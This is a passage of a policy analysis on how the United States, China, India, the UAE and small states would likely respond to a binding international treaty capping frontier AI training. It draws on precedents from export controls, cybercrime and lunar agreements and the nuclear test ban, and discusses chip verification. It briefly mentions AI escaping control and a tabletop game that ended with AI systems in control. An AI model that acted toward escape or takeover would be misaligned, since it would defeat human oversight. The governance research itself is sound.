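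The clearest evidence of a delay comes from Chinese developers. DeepSeek wrote in December 2025 that its new model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because it was trained with less computation. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin, who then led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, gave a 20 per cent chance or less that a Chinese company would overtake the American leaders within three to five years. He said American laboratories could use huge amounts of computing power for research, while Chinese ones needed most of theirs to serve customers. Both companies have some reason to excuse a gap, but they also have a strong reason to impress customers, so the admissions are fairly credible.

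The gap between American and Chinese models is smaller than the roughly fivefold gap in the two countries' computing power. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. This is close to the six months MIRI assumed in its draft treaty. Chinese developers have evidently made up for much of their shortage of computing power in other ways.

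Some of those ways got around the controls. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on about 2,000 H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to stay within the first American limits and which the United States banned in October 2023. V3 is therefore weak evidence that China could do without American chips. Chinese companies have also rented chips abroad, and OpenAI and Anthropic have accused some of them of training on the answers of American models. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand banned chips into China in 2024. The seven-month gap therefore reflects controls that were partly evaded. Nobody knows how large it would have been without any controls, since American companies were already ahead in 2022 and had more money to spend.

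The controls have increased demand for Chinese chips. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said in October 2025 that the company's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 per cent to zero. Chinese officials contributed to the fall by discouraging companies from buying the H20, a weakened Nvidia chip, after the United States reopened sales of it in the summer of 2025. They also limited purchases of the stronger H200, which Trump agreed to allow that December. Huang has a reason to emphasise the loss because he wants to sell in China, but the officials' decisions also suggest that demand for Chinese chips has grown.

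Supply has grown much more slowly than demand. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make no more than 200,000 that year. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations used a much higher estimate of Huawei's output and still calculated that its chips would provide only about 5 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2025, falling to 2 per cent in 2027. Both men support strict controls, but Chinese developers have also had trouble with the chips. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's chips and gone back to Nvidia's. In January 2026 the Chinese company Zhipu released an image generator trained entirely on Huawei hardware, an advance but a much smaller job than training a frontier model.

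The controls explain only part of China's effort to make its own chips. The government created a national chip fund in 2014 and set targets for self-sufficiency the following year. After 2022, private companies, which had preferred Nvidia, also needed a domestic supplier. The hardest part to replace is the Dutch lithography machine that prints the finest circuits. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype but had not yet made working chips with it, and that people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for doing so.

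### China's rare-earth controls

China refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, metals needed for the magnets in cars, weapons and industrial machines. It had restricted exports of other materials in response to chip controls before. On 2 December 2024 the United States restricted sales of the fast memory that AI chips need, and the next day China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in electronics and weapons.

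China introduced the rare-earth controls in April 2025, mainly in response to Trump's tariffs. It required licences for exports of seven of the metals and of magnets containing them, and within weeks some car factories in the United States, Europe and Japan had to stop work. Under a deal reached in June, China issued more licences and the United States lifted new limits on chip-design software. When Washington allowed H20 sales again in July, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to the magnet agreement.

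A second round began on 29 September, when the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. Ten days later China announced that foreign companies would also need its permission to export goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths, and that it would review uses in advanced chips case by case. Trump and Xi agreed on 30 October to suspend both measures for a year. The licensing requirements China had introduced in April and the main American controls on chips stayed in place.

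Retaliation won China some concessions, but not the most advanced chips. It also pushed the United States to develop its own supply, as chip controls had pushed China to do. In July 2025 the Pentagon invested $400 million in MP Materials, which runs the only large American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price. New mines and refineries take years to build, so China's advantage will last for some time, but each time China uses it, other countries have more reason to pay for alternatives.

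### When pressure works

| Outside state and case | What it stood to lose | What it could gain by agreeing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, ozone | Electronics exports | Ten more years and some aid | Joined in 1992 |
| China and India, ozone | Trade in CFCs and products containing them | Payment of their extra costs | Joined in 1991 and 1992 |
| China, India, the US and others, aviation | A small charge on each flight | An exemption for equivalent measures | Joint resistance, and a European retreat |
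| China, missiles | Satellite launches and American technology | An end to sanctions | Repeated, partial promises |
| India, rocket engines | Russian technology | Little until 2005 | Its own engine, then membership |
| China, AI chips | The most advanced chips and machines | No clear offer | Delay, domestic supply and retaliation |

Outsiders joined the Montreal Protocol when its members controlled most of the market and the outsider could afford to comply. South Korea could not replace its American and European customers. China and India had more freedom to stay out, so the parties had to pay them to join, but CFCs were a small part of either economy and could be replaced with other chemicals. Pfluger doubts that other treaties can copy this, since few problems can be solved at such a clear and affordable price. Frontier AI fits this pattern poorly because it has no substitute, and a government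 that expects its military and economic future to depend on AI would not give it up for anything like $40 million.

China complied in part because the bargains covered only particular acts. It could get sanctions lifted by making a promise, and it had good reason to promise as little as possible. Such bargains can stop an obvious transfer, like the sale of a complete missile, but they work badly for know-how and components because a government can deny responsibility or dispute what the promise covered.

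Denial led to self-sufficiency when the outsider had skilled engineers, a government willing to pay for years of failure, and no reliable way to earn the technology back. Even then, denial can be useful for the delay it causes. India's 20-year wait for a rocket engine would be a very long time in AI, and even a year or two could matter if the agreement's members used it to make their own systems safer. But the delay has to affect the dangerous activity, and India's did not slow its missile program, because the missiles needed a different kind of engine.

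Retaliation depended more on what the outsider could withhold than on how much the pressure hurt it. The European charge would have cost Chinese airlines 95 million euros a year, and China responded by threatening to withhold orders worth many times that. Losing the rocket technology hurt India much more, but India had nothing comparable to use against the United States in 1993.

MIRI's draft treaty would deny AI chips to states that don't join. That threat is now much weaker against China, because the United States already withholds its best chips and China has already done much of the work of adapting. An offer to lift the existing controls might now influence China more than a threat to extend them, but the offer would become less valuable as Chinese chips improved.

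## When do outside states write a rival agreement?

Russia refused the main Western-led treaty on cybercrime and campaigned at the United Nations for a replacement. It got a UN treaty, but other governments filled it mostly with rules from the treaty Russia had refused. China and Russia stayed out of an American-led set of principles for the Moon and planned their own research station there.

### The Budapest Convention

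In November 1996 the Council of Europe's committee on crime decided to appoint experts to draft a treaty on computer crime. Criminals could attack a computer in any country, but police could usually act only in their own. The experts and their drafting group met 25 times between April 1997 and December 2000 but published no draft until April 2000, according to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2001). Canada, Japan, South Africa and the United States took part alongside the Council's members. The treaty opened for signature in Budapest in November 2001. Its parties must outlaw offences such as hacking and computer fraud, give their police powers to preserve and search data, and help one another's investigations.

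Police who want data stored abroad normally have to ask the other country's government, which can refuse. Article 32(b) lets them skip that step if someone with the legal authority to disclose the data agrees. With a witness's permission, a French detective could read the witness's emails on a server in another member state without contacting that state's authorities. Russia objected that this weakened a state's control over evidence on its own territory.

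Pavlova, Painter and Ashton-Hart (2026), in *Has Russia Overplayed Its Hand in UN Cyber Negotiations?*, think Russia's real aim was a treaty that outlawed much more online content. Russia's later drafts support this view. Russia had little reason to complain of exclusion, since it belonged to the Council of Europe at the time and had taken part in the negotiations.

India had a better claim. According to EU Cyber Direct, a European project on cyber diplomacy, India considered the treaty discriminatory because others had drafted it without India, although it had largely aligned its own laws with the text. It also shared Russia's objection to Article 32(b). India would have had to apply to join. *From Budapest to Hanoi* (Propp and Kennedy-Mayo, 2025) explains that most countries outside the Council need the unanimous consent of the existing parties and a two-thirds vote of the Council's ministers,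 after a review of their laws.

South Africa, by contrast, helped draft the treaty and signed it, but never ratified it because of concerns about sovereignty. Brazil had no part in the drafting and complained about that for years, then joined in 2022.

### Russia's campaign at the United Nations

Russia pressed for a UN cybercrime treaty at a crime congress in Brazil in 2010 and sent the General Assembly a full draft in 2017. Western governments replied that countries should join the Budapest Convention instead. Many countries did not want to, and some had already written regional treaties, including an Arab League convention in 2010 and an African Union one in 2014. In December 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60 to start negotiations. Fewer than half of the UN's members voted in favor, but the resolution passed because abstentions do not count.

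The talks began in 2022, days after Russia invaded Ukraine. Western states had voted against holding them, but most took part anyway. Canada, for example, became a vocal member of the negotiating committee. Russia wanted the treaty to cover incitement to "subversive activity" and vaguely defined extremism. The Algerian chair, whose appointment Western states had also opposed, left these offences out but agreed that negotiators would return to them later. At the last session, in August 2024, Iran forced seven votes to try to remove human rights safeguards. Only about 20 countries supported it each time. The General Assembly adopted the treaty by consensus on 24 December 2024.

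The Council of Europe's *Conventions on cybercrime* (2024) finds eight of the UN treaty's offences "more or less identical" to those in the Budapest Convention. The investigative powers are also nearly the same. The UN treaty's negotiators added offences such as grooming children online and sharing intimate images without consent. They left out the Budapest Convention's cross-border access rule, so Russia did win on the one provision it had officially refused to accept.

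The UN cybercrime treaty opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, and 72 signatories, including the European Union, signed in the first two days. In May 2026 Pavlova and colleagues wrote that its momentum was slowing and named six large economies that were holding back. Four of them (Germany, Canada, Indonesia and India) had signed by the end of September, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, counts 96 signatories by 4 December. The treaty needs 40 ratifications to enter into force and has three, from Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. Qatar considers the articles on child abuse material, grooming and intimate images contrary to Islamic law and its national values, and has rejected them. Russia has not ratified yet. It plans to do so with its own reservations,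 according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism,’ ‘subversion’*.

India's signature gives some support to its old complaint that it had no part in writing the Budapest rules, because it accepted most of them in a text it had helped negotiate. But the new text also left out Article 32(b), so it is hard to tell whether that omission or India's role in the negotiations mattered more.

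### What Western states gained and lost

Joining the talks let Western governments help exclude the speech offences Russia proposed and add safeguards. The treaty bars anyone from interpreting it as permitting the suppression of free expression, and it lets a government refuse a request for help that it believes is aimed at someone's political opinions.

More than ten countries also joined the Budapest Convention during the UN negotiations. It had 82 parties in June 2026, and 13 more countries had invitations to join, including Mexico, South Korea and Malaysia, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). Pavlova and colleagues suggest that once the UN talks had started, joining the older treaty no longer looked like opposition to them.

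In return, Western states gave up their position that the world needed only one cybercrime treaty and agreed to more talks. The General Assembly asked for two negotiating sessions before the end of 2027 on a protocol, an additional treaty that could cover more offences. The parties could adopt it by a two-thirds majority, but it would bind only the states that chose to join it. Russia has already submitted a draft that includes extremism, while the United States calls the discussion premature, according to Digital Watch's *UN Cybercrime Convention Protocol talks reveal competing visions*. A dispute over the role of non-governmental groups is holding up the rules for the parties' meetings, and was still unsettled in late November according to Anjum and Abdalla (2026), *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*

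Human rights groups and technology companies think Western states conceded too much. Parties to the treaty must help one another collect electronic evidence of any "serious crime", meaning any offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years. A government that punishes criticism that harshly could therefore request a critic's data, even though the treaty does not make criticism an offence. The receiving country can refuse, but the treaty's critics worry that smaller or weaker states will not.

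The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research organisation in Geneva, takes the signatures in Hanoi as proof that the treaty's final text had allayed Western governments' concerns. But according to Just Security's *The Promise and Peril of the U.N. Convention Against Cybercrime*, Britain and Australia argued that signing would let them influence how the treaty works. A government might well sign for that reason and still have those concerns.

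If Western states had boycotted the talks, Russia might still have failed to get its speech offences, because so few countries voted with Iran on the safeguards. But Western delegations did much of the work of proposing those safeguards. Taking part did not oblige them to join. The United States accepted the text in the General Assembly but has not signed it. Most of the electronic evidence that other countries' police want is under the jurisdiction of the United States and a few allies, so the treaty will be much less useful without them.

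### Two plans for the Moon

In October 2020 the United States and seven other countries signed the Artemis Accords. NASA (2026) describes the accords as practical principles for countries taking part in Artemis, its programme to return astronauts to the Moon. American officials wrote the first draft and consulted a few partners. The accords are not legally binding, but the signatories promise to share scientific data, help astronauts in distress and make their equipment compatible.

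Two of the principles are controversial. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim territory on the Moon, and the Accords state that extracting resources there does not inherently amount to such a claim. They also provide for "safety zones" around a country's operations, where others should coordinate with it to avoid interference. In *U.S. policy puts the safe development of space at risk* (2020), Aaron Boley and Michael Byers objected that the United States was spreading its own reading of the 1967 treaty through deals with individual partners instead of negotiating at the UN. The number of signatures matters because the way states apply a treaty can affect how lawyers later interpret it.

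Any country may sign the Artemis Accords, but China would gain little by doing so, because American law has since 2011 barred NASA from spending money on direct cooperation with the Chinese government without special approval. Russia was a partner in the International Space Station and had discussed building part of an American-led station orbiting the Moon. But in October 2020 Dmitry Rogozin, then head of Russia's space agency, said the project was too centred on the United States.

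Five months later China and Russia agreed to build the International Lunar Research Station near the Moon's south pole, with a first stage due by 2035. The two governments followed this with a binding agreement in 2022. Other countries join through separate agreements, mostly with China's space agency, and universities and research institutes can join too. In April 2025 China counted 17 participating countries and international organisations, including Pakistan, Belarus, Venezuela, Egypt and South Africa.

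The Artemis Accords have far more members. Uzbekistan became the 77th signatory on 19 October 2026, according to NASA (2026). But a country can sign the Accords without contributing anything to a Moon mission, so membership is a poor guide to which project has more equipment or money.

| Agreement | Main sponsors | Legal form | Membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention (2001) | Council of Europe members and the US | Treaty in force | 82 parties in June 2026 |
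| UN cybercrime convention (2024) | Russia, then a UN committee | Treaty not yet in force | 96 signatories and three ratifications in December 2026 |
| Artemis Accords (2020) | United States | Non-binding principles | 77 signatories in October 2026 |
| Lunar research station (2021) | China and Russia | Binding agreement between the sponsors, separate agreements with others | 17 countries and organisations in April 2025 |

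Neither lunar group forbids its members from joining the other, and at least two countries belong to both. Thailand joined the research station in April 2024 and signed the Accords that December. Senegal joined the station in 2024 and signed the Accords the following year.

India had no part in drafting either the Budapest Convention or the Artemis Accords, but it signed the Accords in 2023. The Accords are not legally binding, and the United States announced at the same time that NASA would train Indian astronauts. India seems to object less to agreements written by others when they are voluntary and come with something it wants.

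### What a rival agreement needs

Russia has sought two UN treaties, one on cybercrime and one on information security, and comparing them shows how much such efforts depend on other states being dissatisfied too. Russia has pursued the information security treaty, which would cover how states behave online, since 1998. But when it submitted a draft in 2023, only Belarus, North Korea, Nicaragua and Syria supported it, according to Pavlova and colleagues. Most governments thought that existing law was enough or that the subject was not ready for binding rules. On cybercrime, by contrast, many developing countries wanted help with investigations and disliked being asked to join a European treaty.

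A sponsor also needs a forum where opponents can't block its proposal. Russia needed only a simple majority in the General Assembly to start the cybercrime talks. The UN's committee on outer space works by consensus, so the United States could have blocked any rules China and Russia proposed there. They set up a project outside the committee instead, as China has done on AI with the World AI Cooperation Organization. States in strong positions also form their own groups, as the United States has done with Pax Silica on AI supply chains.

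A project outside the UN takes much more money than a diplomatic campaign. China can afford one, and in 2024 it brought back the first samples from the far side of the Moon. Russia's last lunar lander crashed in 2023, and Russia could not have offered partners a credible lunar station on its own. Its campaign for a cybercrime treaty took little besides diplomats' time. The treaty will be expensive to carry out, though, because poorer countries need training and equipment. Pavlova and colleagues report that the United States has cut its funding for this work and that other donors have not replaced it.

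### Divided rules or a wider bargain

A state engages in what political scientists call forum shopping when it takes an issue to the institution most likely to give it the result it wants. In *Contested Multilateralism*, Julia Morse and Robert Keohane (2014) describe a broader pattern in which dissatisfied states use one institution to challenge another. They may move the subject to an existing body with more favourable rules, as Russia did with cybercrime, or create a new one, as China and Russia did for the Moon. Morse and Keohane expect this when a coalition cannot reform the existing institution and has a credible alternative. They do not assume the result will be harmful.

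Others think overlapping agreements mostly help powerful states. *The Empire's New Clothes* (Eyal Benvenisti and George Downs, 2007) argues that when many institutions cover the same subject, strong states can abandon one that stops serving them, while weaker states struggle to build lasting coalitions across all of them. *The Power and Peril of International Regime Complexity* (Daniel Drezner, 2009) adds that overlapping rules favour governments with many lawyers and diplomats. *Regime Shifting* (Laurence Helfer, 2004) offers a more hopeful view of weaker states' prospects. When developing countries disliked the World Trade Organization's patent rules, they took the subject to bodies concerned with health, biodiversity and human rights, and used what they won there to press for changes in trade law.

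The cybercrime talks support parts of both views. Developing countries provided many of the votes that started the talks, and they got a treaty that any UN member can join. But the negotiations strained small governments, some of which had to send the officials who normally handled cybercrime cases. Pavlova and colleagues think exhaustion did more than real agreement to produce the final compromise. And the United States can still decide how much evidence the treaty's parties get from American companies.

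The two cybercrime treaties have not divided countries much between separate sets of rules so far. Just Security reports that 32 of the countries that signed the newer treaty in Hanoi were already parties to the Budapest Convention, and they can carry out both. Russia's challenge produced a wider bargain because Western police want help from countries that will never join the Budapest Convention, and those countries want data held by Western companies. A protocol with broad speech offences could still split the parties.

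Neither side needs the other's help to land on the Moon. The two groups have separate partners and equipment but still operate under the same law. The United States, China and Russia are all parties to the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, and China has not published a competing set of rules on mining. A UN working group on space resources is due to finish its work in 2027, but it decides by consensus, so any of the three can block its conclusions. Both projects are aimed at the south pole, which probably has ice that a base could use for water and fuel. If an American crew declared a safety zone around a deposit that China also wanted for its station, the treaty would require each side to consider the other's interests and consult about harmful interference, but it does not specify who would have to move.

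## How would each kind of outside state probably respond to a binding AI treaty?

The United States and China would probably refuse a binding treaty on frontier AI that others had written. A state with large data centres but no chip industry would more likely object and then bargain, and a small state would probably promise to cooperate. These forecasts are judgements based on other fields, because no government has yet faced an international legal limit on AI training. They assume the treaty caps frontier training, requires its parties to accept inspectors and restricts their AI trade with outsiders.

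| Outside state | Likeliest first response | Likeliest later response | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, outside a treaty led by middle powers | Refuses, and presses members to exempt its companies | Stays out while its companies follow some of the rules | High, then moderate |
| China, outside a treaty led by the United States | Denounces the treaty and proposes talks at the UN | Adopts some rules by itself, and joins only a renegotiated text | High, then moderate |
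| State with talent and data centres, outside a US–China treaty | Objects to the hierarchy but stays under the cap | Joins in return for chips and a say | Moderate for both |
| Small state that could host restricted work | Says little or promises to cooperate | Gives way under pressure but enforces the rules weakly | Moderate, then low |

### How AI differs from the older cases

Technology denial should work better for AI than it did for rockets, because few companies make advanced chips or the machines that produce them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) advises governments to track chips through this supply chain instead of searching for secret data centres. It adds that export controls keep chips in fewer countries, which reduces the number of governments whose participation matters.

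AI models are easy to copy, which weakens a treaty that limits training runs. Each country that wanted nuclear weapons had to make or obtain its own fissile material, but a state can skip the training run by stealing or downloading a model's weights, though it still needs chips to run many copies.

Outsiders also copy ideas from the parties, which could help a treaty because a pause among the parties would slow outsiders too. In Gan's model, a country six months behind the leader initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower loses that source and needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. The 81 per cent follows from Gan's assumptions and is not a measurement.

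Private companies build frontier models, whereas governments controlled nearly all nuclear programmes, so a government may not know whether it is complying with an AI treaty. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, found that governments in a simulated crisis had to rely on what the developer chose to share. A company may also follow a foreign treaty that its own government rejects.

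AI progresses so quickly that every precedent in which an outsider slowly came to accept a treaty's terms is a weaker guide. China stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere 17 years after the test ban and took 24 years to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In Gan's model, the follower's catch-up time falls by more than half during a two-year pause.

### The United States outside a treaty led by middle powers

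The American government would probably reject the treaty within days and threaten to impose tariffs or cut off American chips and models if members applied it to American companies. If the treaty bound only the members' own laboratories, the United States would have much less reason to fight it and might treat it as it treated the landmine ban.

Later, the United States would probably stay outside the treaty while its companies followed the testing and reporting rules in member countries, where they have customers. *Treaty-Following AI*, a legal paper, suggests one way to write such rules. Developers would build AI agents that obey their users except when an instruction would break a particular treaty, and middle powers could require this of any agent sold in their markets. This requirement would govern what agents do in those markets but not limit what an American laboratory trains at home.

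The European charge on foreign airlines is the closest precedent, because Europe also tried to regulate foreign companies through access to its territory, and retreated within a year. But the airlines and their governments both opposed the charge, while some American AI companies have asked for rules and signed the Paris Call. The American government would therefore be protecting companies that partly disagree with it. The treaty's members would also be more vulnerable to American pressure than Europe was, since they would depend on American suppliers for both chips and models.

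A serious accident with an American model would change this forecast the most. A frightened public might demand international rules, but the government might also take over the leading laboratories for security reasons, which would make it less willing to admit foreign inspectors. A new president could sign the treaty, but the Senate might still block it.

### China outside a treaty led by the United States

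China would probably call the treaty a closed group that protects the American lead, and propose negotiations at the UN instead. It might also announce some restraint of its own. When it declined the military AI declaration in A Coruña, China said it would not enter an AI arms race but would modernise its forces based on its own security needs, Geopolitechs reports. Such a promise barely constrains China, because China decides what it means and there are no inspections.

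The test ban of 1963 is the closest precedent. China called it a fraud and kept testing in the atmosphere until it no longer needed to. Recent nuclear diplomacy offers similar evidence. After the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026, Trump proposed a new one that would include China. In The Star's *US unlikely to convince China to join new nuclear arms control agreement* (2026), the analyst Tong Zhao says China has little incentive to agree, partly because American conduct towards Venezuela, Iran and Greenland has reduced international pressure on it.

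The comparison with the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty fails in two ways. First, China had no bomb in 1963, and the treaty would have made its first one harder to test. China now has AI models only months behind the American ones and could negotiate as a near equal. Second, China had no reason to fear that its own bomb would escape its control. Chinese leaders have said publicly that AI might escape control, so they have a reason to want limits even if they distrust the country proposing them.

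China would probably write some of the treaty's rules, such as incident reporting, into its own law while refusing to join. It would be much more likely to join if the United States reopened negotiations on the text and offered to lift its chip controls.

### A state with data centres outside a US–China treaty

India and the United Arab Emirates both have skilled engineers and large data centres, but neither has a leading frontier developer. If the United States and China agreed on a cap, India would probably complain about a new hierarchy in public and the UAE in private. Both would stay under the cap while they negotiated, since they could not easily replace their imported chips.

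At present such states can play the large powers off against each other. *Brokerage in the Black Box (2026)* describes AI governance as divided among market-led American, state-led Chinese and rights-based European models. Chatham House thinks the UAE chose to align with the United States from a position of strength, as the first foreign partner in the Stargate data centre project. A US–China treaty would remove much of that strength, because the UAE could no longer turn to one power if the other refused to supply it.

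The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the closest precedent, since the two leading powers of the day wrote most of it. India refused it and eventually got nuclear trade without joining. But India could make plutonium at home, whereas no state in this position can make frontier chips without foreign machines. Such a state would therefore probably join within a few years if it got chips and some influence over the rules in return. South Korea similarly joined the ozone treaty to protect its exports.

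South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands would have much more bargaining power, because the chip restrictions would not work without their companies. They could demand a seat before cooperating. Scher and colleagues expect that the Executive Council in their draft treaty may later admit states with significant power or specific leverage over AI.

Other planners pay less attention to these states. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, about a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes the United States and China "and by extension the rest of the world" agreeing to a pause. India did not accept that kind of extension in 1968, when it declined to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union had led in drafting.

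Training methods that needed far fewer chips would change this forecast. A state that could reach the frontier with the hardware it already had could refuse for as long as India has.

### A small state that could host restricted work

A country with cheap electricity and a few thousand chips could attract a company trying to escape the cap. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips would take a little over two days to pass the 10²⁴ operations their draft allows, and about eight months to reach 10²⁶. Scher and Thiergart warn that companies could also spread one training run over several sites of about this size.

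Most small states would probably promise to cooperate, because they have no frontier industry to protect and a lot to lose from sanctions. A few might first quietly accept business from AI developers trying to avoid the treaty.

Tax havens are the closest precedent for states that might host restricted AI work. In 2000 the OECD listed 35 of them, and by April 2002 all but seven had promised to share tax information. Many of the promises achieved little until the United States and the G20 pressed for automatic reporting in the following decade. A state hosting restricted AI work might likewise pass a law quickly and then rarely check what its data centres do.

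The parties would have to act within weeks, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once copies of it have spread. They would therefore probably apply much harsher pressure than the OECD did over lost tax, some of which a government can recover years later. A data centre full of advanced chips is also easier to find than a secret bank account.

The small state could hold out much longer if a great power protected it. If the United States or China was outside the treaty and its companies wanted to use the site, the members' threats would have little effect.

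### What games and surveys have tested

No known game or survey has specifically tested how states would respond to an AI treaty from outside it. The nearest tests are two tabletop games by the AI Futures Project. In one, the United States led a successful international pause. In the other, the player running China was competent and worried about AI takeover, while the other players acted as they expected real governments and laboratories to act. China could not interest the United States in a deal, and even Brazil would not support China's proposal because it was afraid to oppose the United States. The game ended with AI systems in control.

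The result fits the forecast that the United States would refuse a treaty led by others and press its partners to do the same. But it comes from a single game that began about nine months before superintelligence, so China had little time to build a coalition.

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on a larger set of 43 games, run over four years, in which people played governments and AI developers. The facilitators found that races were destabilising and that companies' interests were hard to reconcile with national ones. Their observations support the general worry about races, but the games were not about treaty membership.

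The largest survey, by the Council on Foreign Relations, received 362 responses between April and June 2026, 237 of them complete. Brandt and Segal report the results in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*. More than 80 per cent of respondents expected AI governance in 2035 to be closer to fragmented than to coherent. The largest group chose a US–China agreement as the most likely driver of a binding multilateral framework, if one emerged. Brandt and Segal comment in a summary of the results that such an agreement would leave most of the world on the sidelines.

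More than 70 per cent of the respondents thought a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent, and 43 per cent thought a binding treaty would concentrate frontier AI in fewer hands, an outcome many developing countries fear. More than half expected the ability to build frontier AI to spread to dozens of states and other actors by 2035. If that happens, chip restrictions will become much less effective.

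The Council recruited respondents from its own members and a network of foreign policy institutes. Of those who gave a location, 84 per cent lived in North America, and under 1 per cent in each of Latin America, the Middle East, sub-Saharan Africa, and South and Southeast Asia. The survey is therefore reasonable evidence of what American experts expect but almost no evidence of how India, Brazil or the UAE would react.

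### Verification as a condition of joining

A state that joins a serious AI treaty would have to admit inspectors, which it can refuse to do if it stays outside. More intrusive inspections would therefore give outside states more reason not to join.

According to Scher and Thiergart, inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if the host let them in. Chips could instead report their own location, but a government that extracted a chip's secret key could fake the report.

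Proving that known chips are not training a forbidden model is harder, because the same chips can also serve customers. Inspectors could repeat part of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. They could also limit the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128, for example, might have fast internal links but only a slow outside link, enough to answer users' questions but not to join a large training run. A rival power might find this easier to accept, because inspectors would need access to the building but not to the company's code. The tamper-resistant processor that Aarne and Petrie analyse could also check a chip's work. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years.

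They concluded that governments could probably verify many agreements even at short notice if they allowed enough physical access, although most of the technical methods still needed years of research. That is encouraging for states willing to open their data centres, but it doesn't help much if the United States or China refuses to admit the other's inspectors.

Gan's model also implies that giving China chips in return for joining would make the treaty harder to enforce. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in secret in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The United States would therefore have to ask for more intrusive inspections while making its most attractive offer. Supplying the chips in stages, as inspectors gained access, would reduce the risk to both sides.

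Aarne and Petrie also warn that if a treaty relies only on monitoring, a party can suddenly break it and use all its chips to race ahead. Hardware that blocks forbidden training would reduce that head start, but a newcomer would have to run its data centres on chips that other governments had helped to lock.

For a small state, the cost of inspections may matter more than secrecy. It gets most of the treaty's safety benefit without joining, so even a modest cost could keep it out. The parties could pay for inspections and do fewer of them in states with less to inspect. The International Atomic Energy Agency exempts states with very little nuclear material from most routine inspections, though it tightened the rules in 2005 after deciding they left a gap. An AI treaty could include a similar exemption for states without large clusters, as long as they had to report new chips before installing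 them.

### The test ban that never entered into force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, including the underground ones that the 1963 treaty allowed. It is still not in force, mainly because its drafters gave too many states the power to block it.

Negotiations on a nuclear test ban began in Geneva in January 1994, in a conference that worked by consensus. India had called for an end to nuclear testing since the 1950s, but it also wanted a deadline for disarmament and a ban on laboratory methods that would let the nuclear powers improve their weapons without explosions. In June 1996 its negotiator, Arundhati Ghose, complained that the treaty seemed "shaped more by the technological preferences of the nuclear-weapon States" than by disarmament, according to the United Nations' *Disagreement Remains on Key Issues in Nuclear Test-Ban Talks* (1996).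 India said it would not sign and withdrew its stations from the planned monitoring network.

On 28 June, after India's announcement, a new rule on entry into force appeared in the draft. Under Article XIV, all 44 states named in an annex have to ratify the treaty before it binds anyone. All 44, including India, had nuclear reactors. Britain, China and Russia had pressed for such a rule because they did not want to give up testing while India, Pakistan and Israel could still test.

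Indian diplomats saw the entry-into-force rule as an attempt to impose obligations on a country that had already refused. Strictly, it imposed none, but it made India responsible for holding up everyone else. In August Ghose said that the draft violated India's sovereignty and that India would block it (RFE/RL, 1996). The American negotiator, Stephen Ledogar, called India "insincere" and said it only wanted to keep its nuclear option. India's tests in May 1998 suggest he was at least partly right. A better rule might still not have persuaded India to sign, but it would have let the treaty take effect without India.

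Australia took the text of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3 on 10 September 1996. The vote bypassed India's veto over adopting the treaty but could not change Article XIV, which requires 44 named states to ratify before the treaty enters into force. In July 2026, Tonga became the 179th state to ratify, according to the CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region* (2026). Nine of the 44 required ratifications are still missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Each of the nine can cite the others' absence as a reason to wait.

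*UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that the United States has accused China and Russia of very small secret tests, which both deny. Inspectors could visit the sites if the test ban treaty were in force. Without inspections, the dispute has continued, and Trump has threatened to resume American testing. In the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), Daryl Kimball calls for the nuclear powers to agree on voluntary checks until the treaty takes effect.

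The treaty has still done some good. Its monitoring network is operating, and North Korea is the only country that has openly tested since 1998. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) says that all the signatories comply, although the American accusations put that in doubt. Governments seem able to follow a rule for decades before it becomes binding if they do not badly want to break it.

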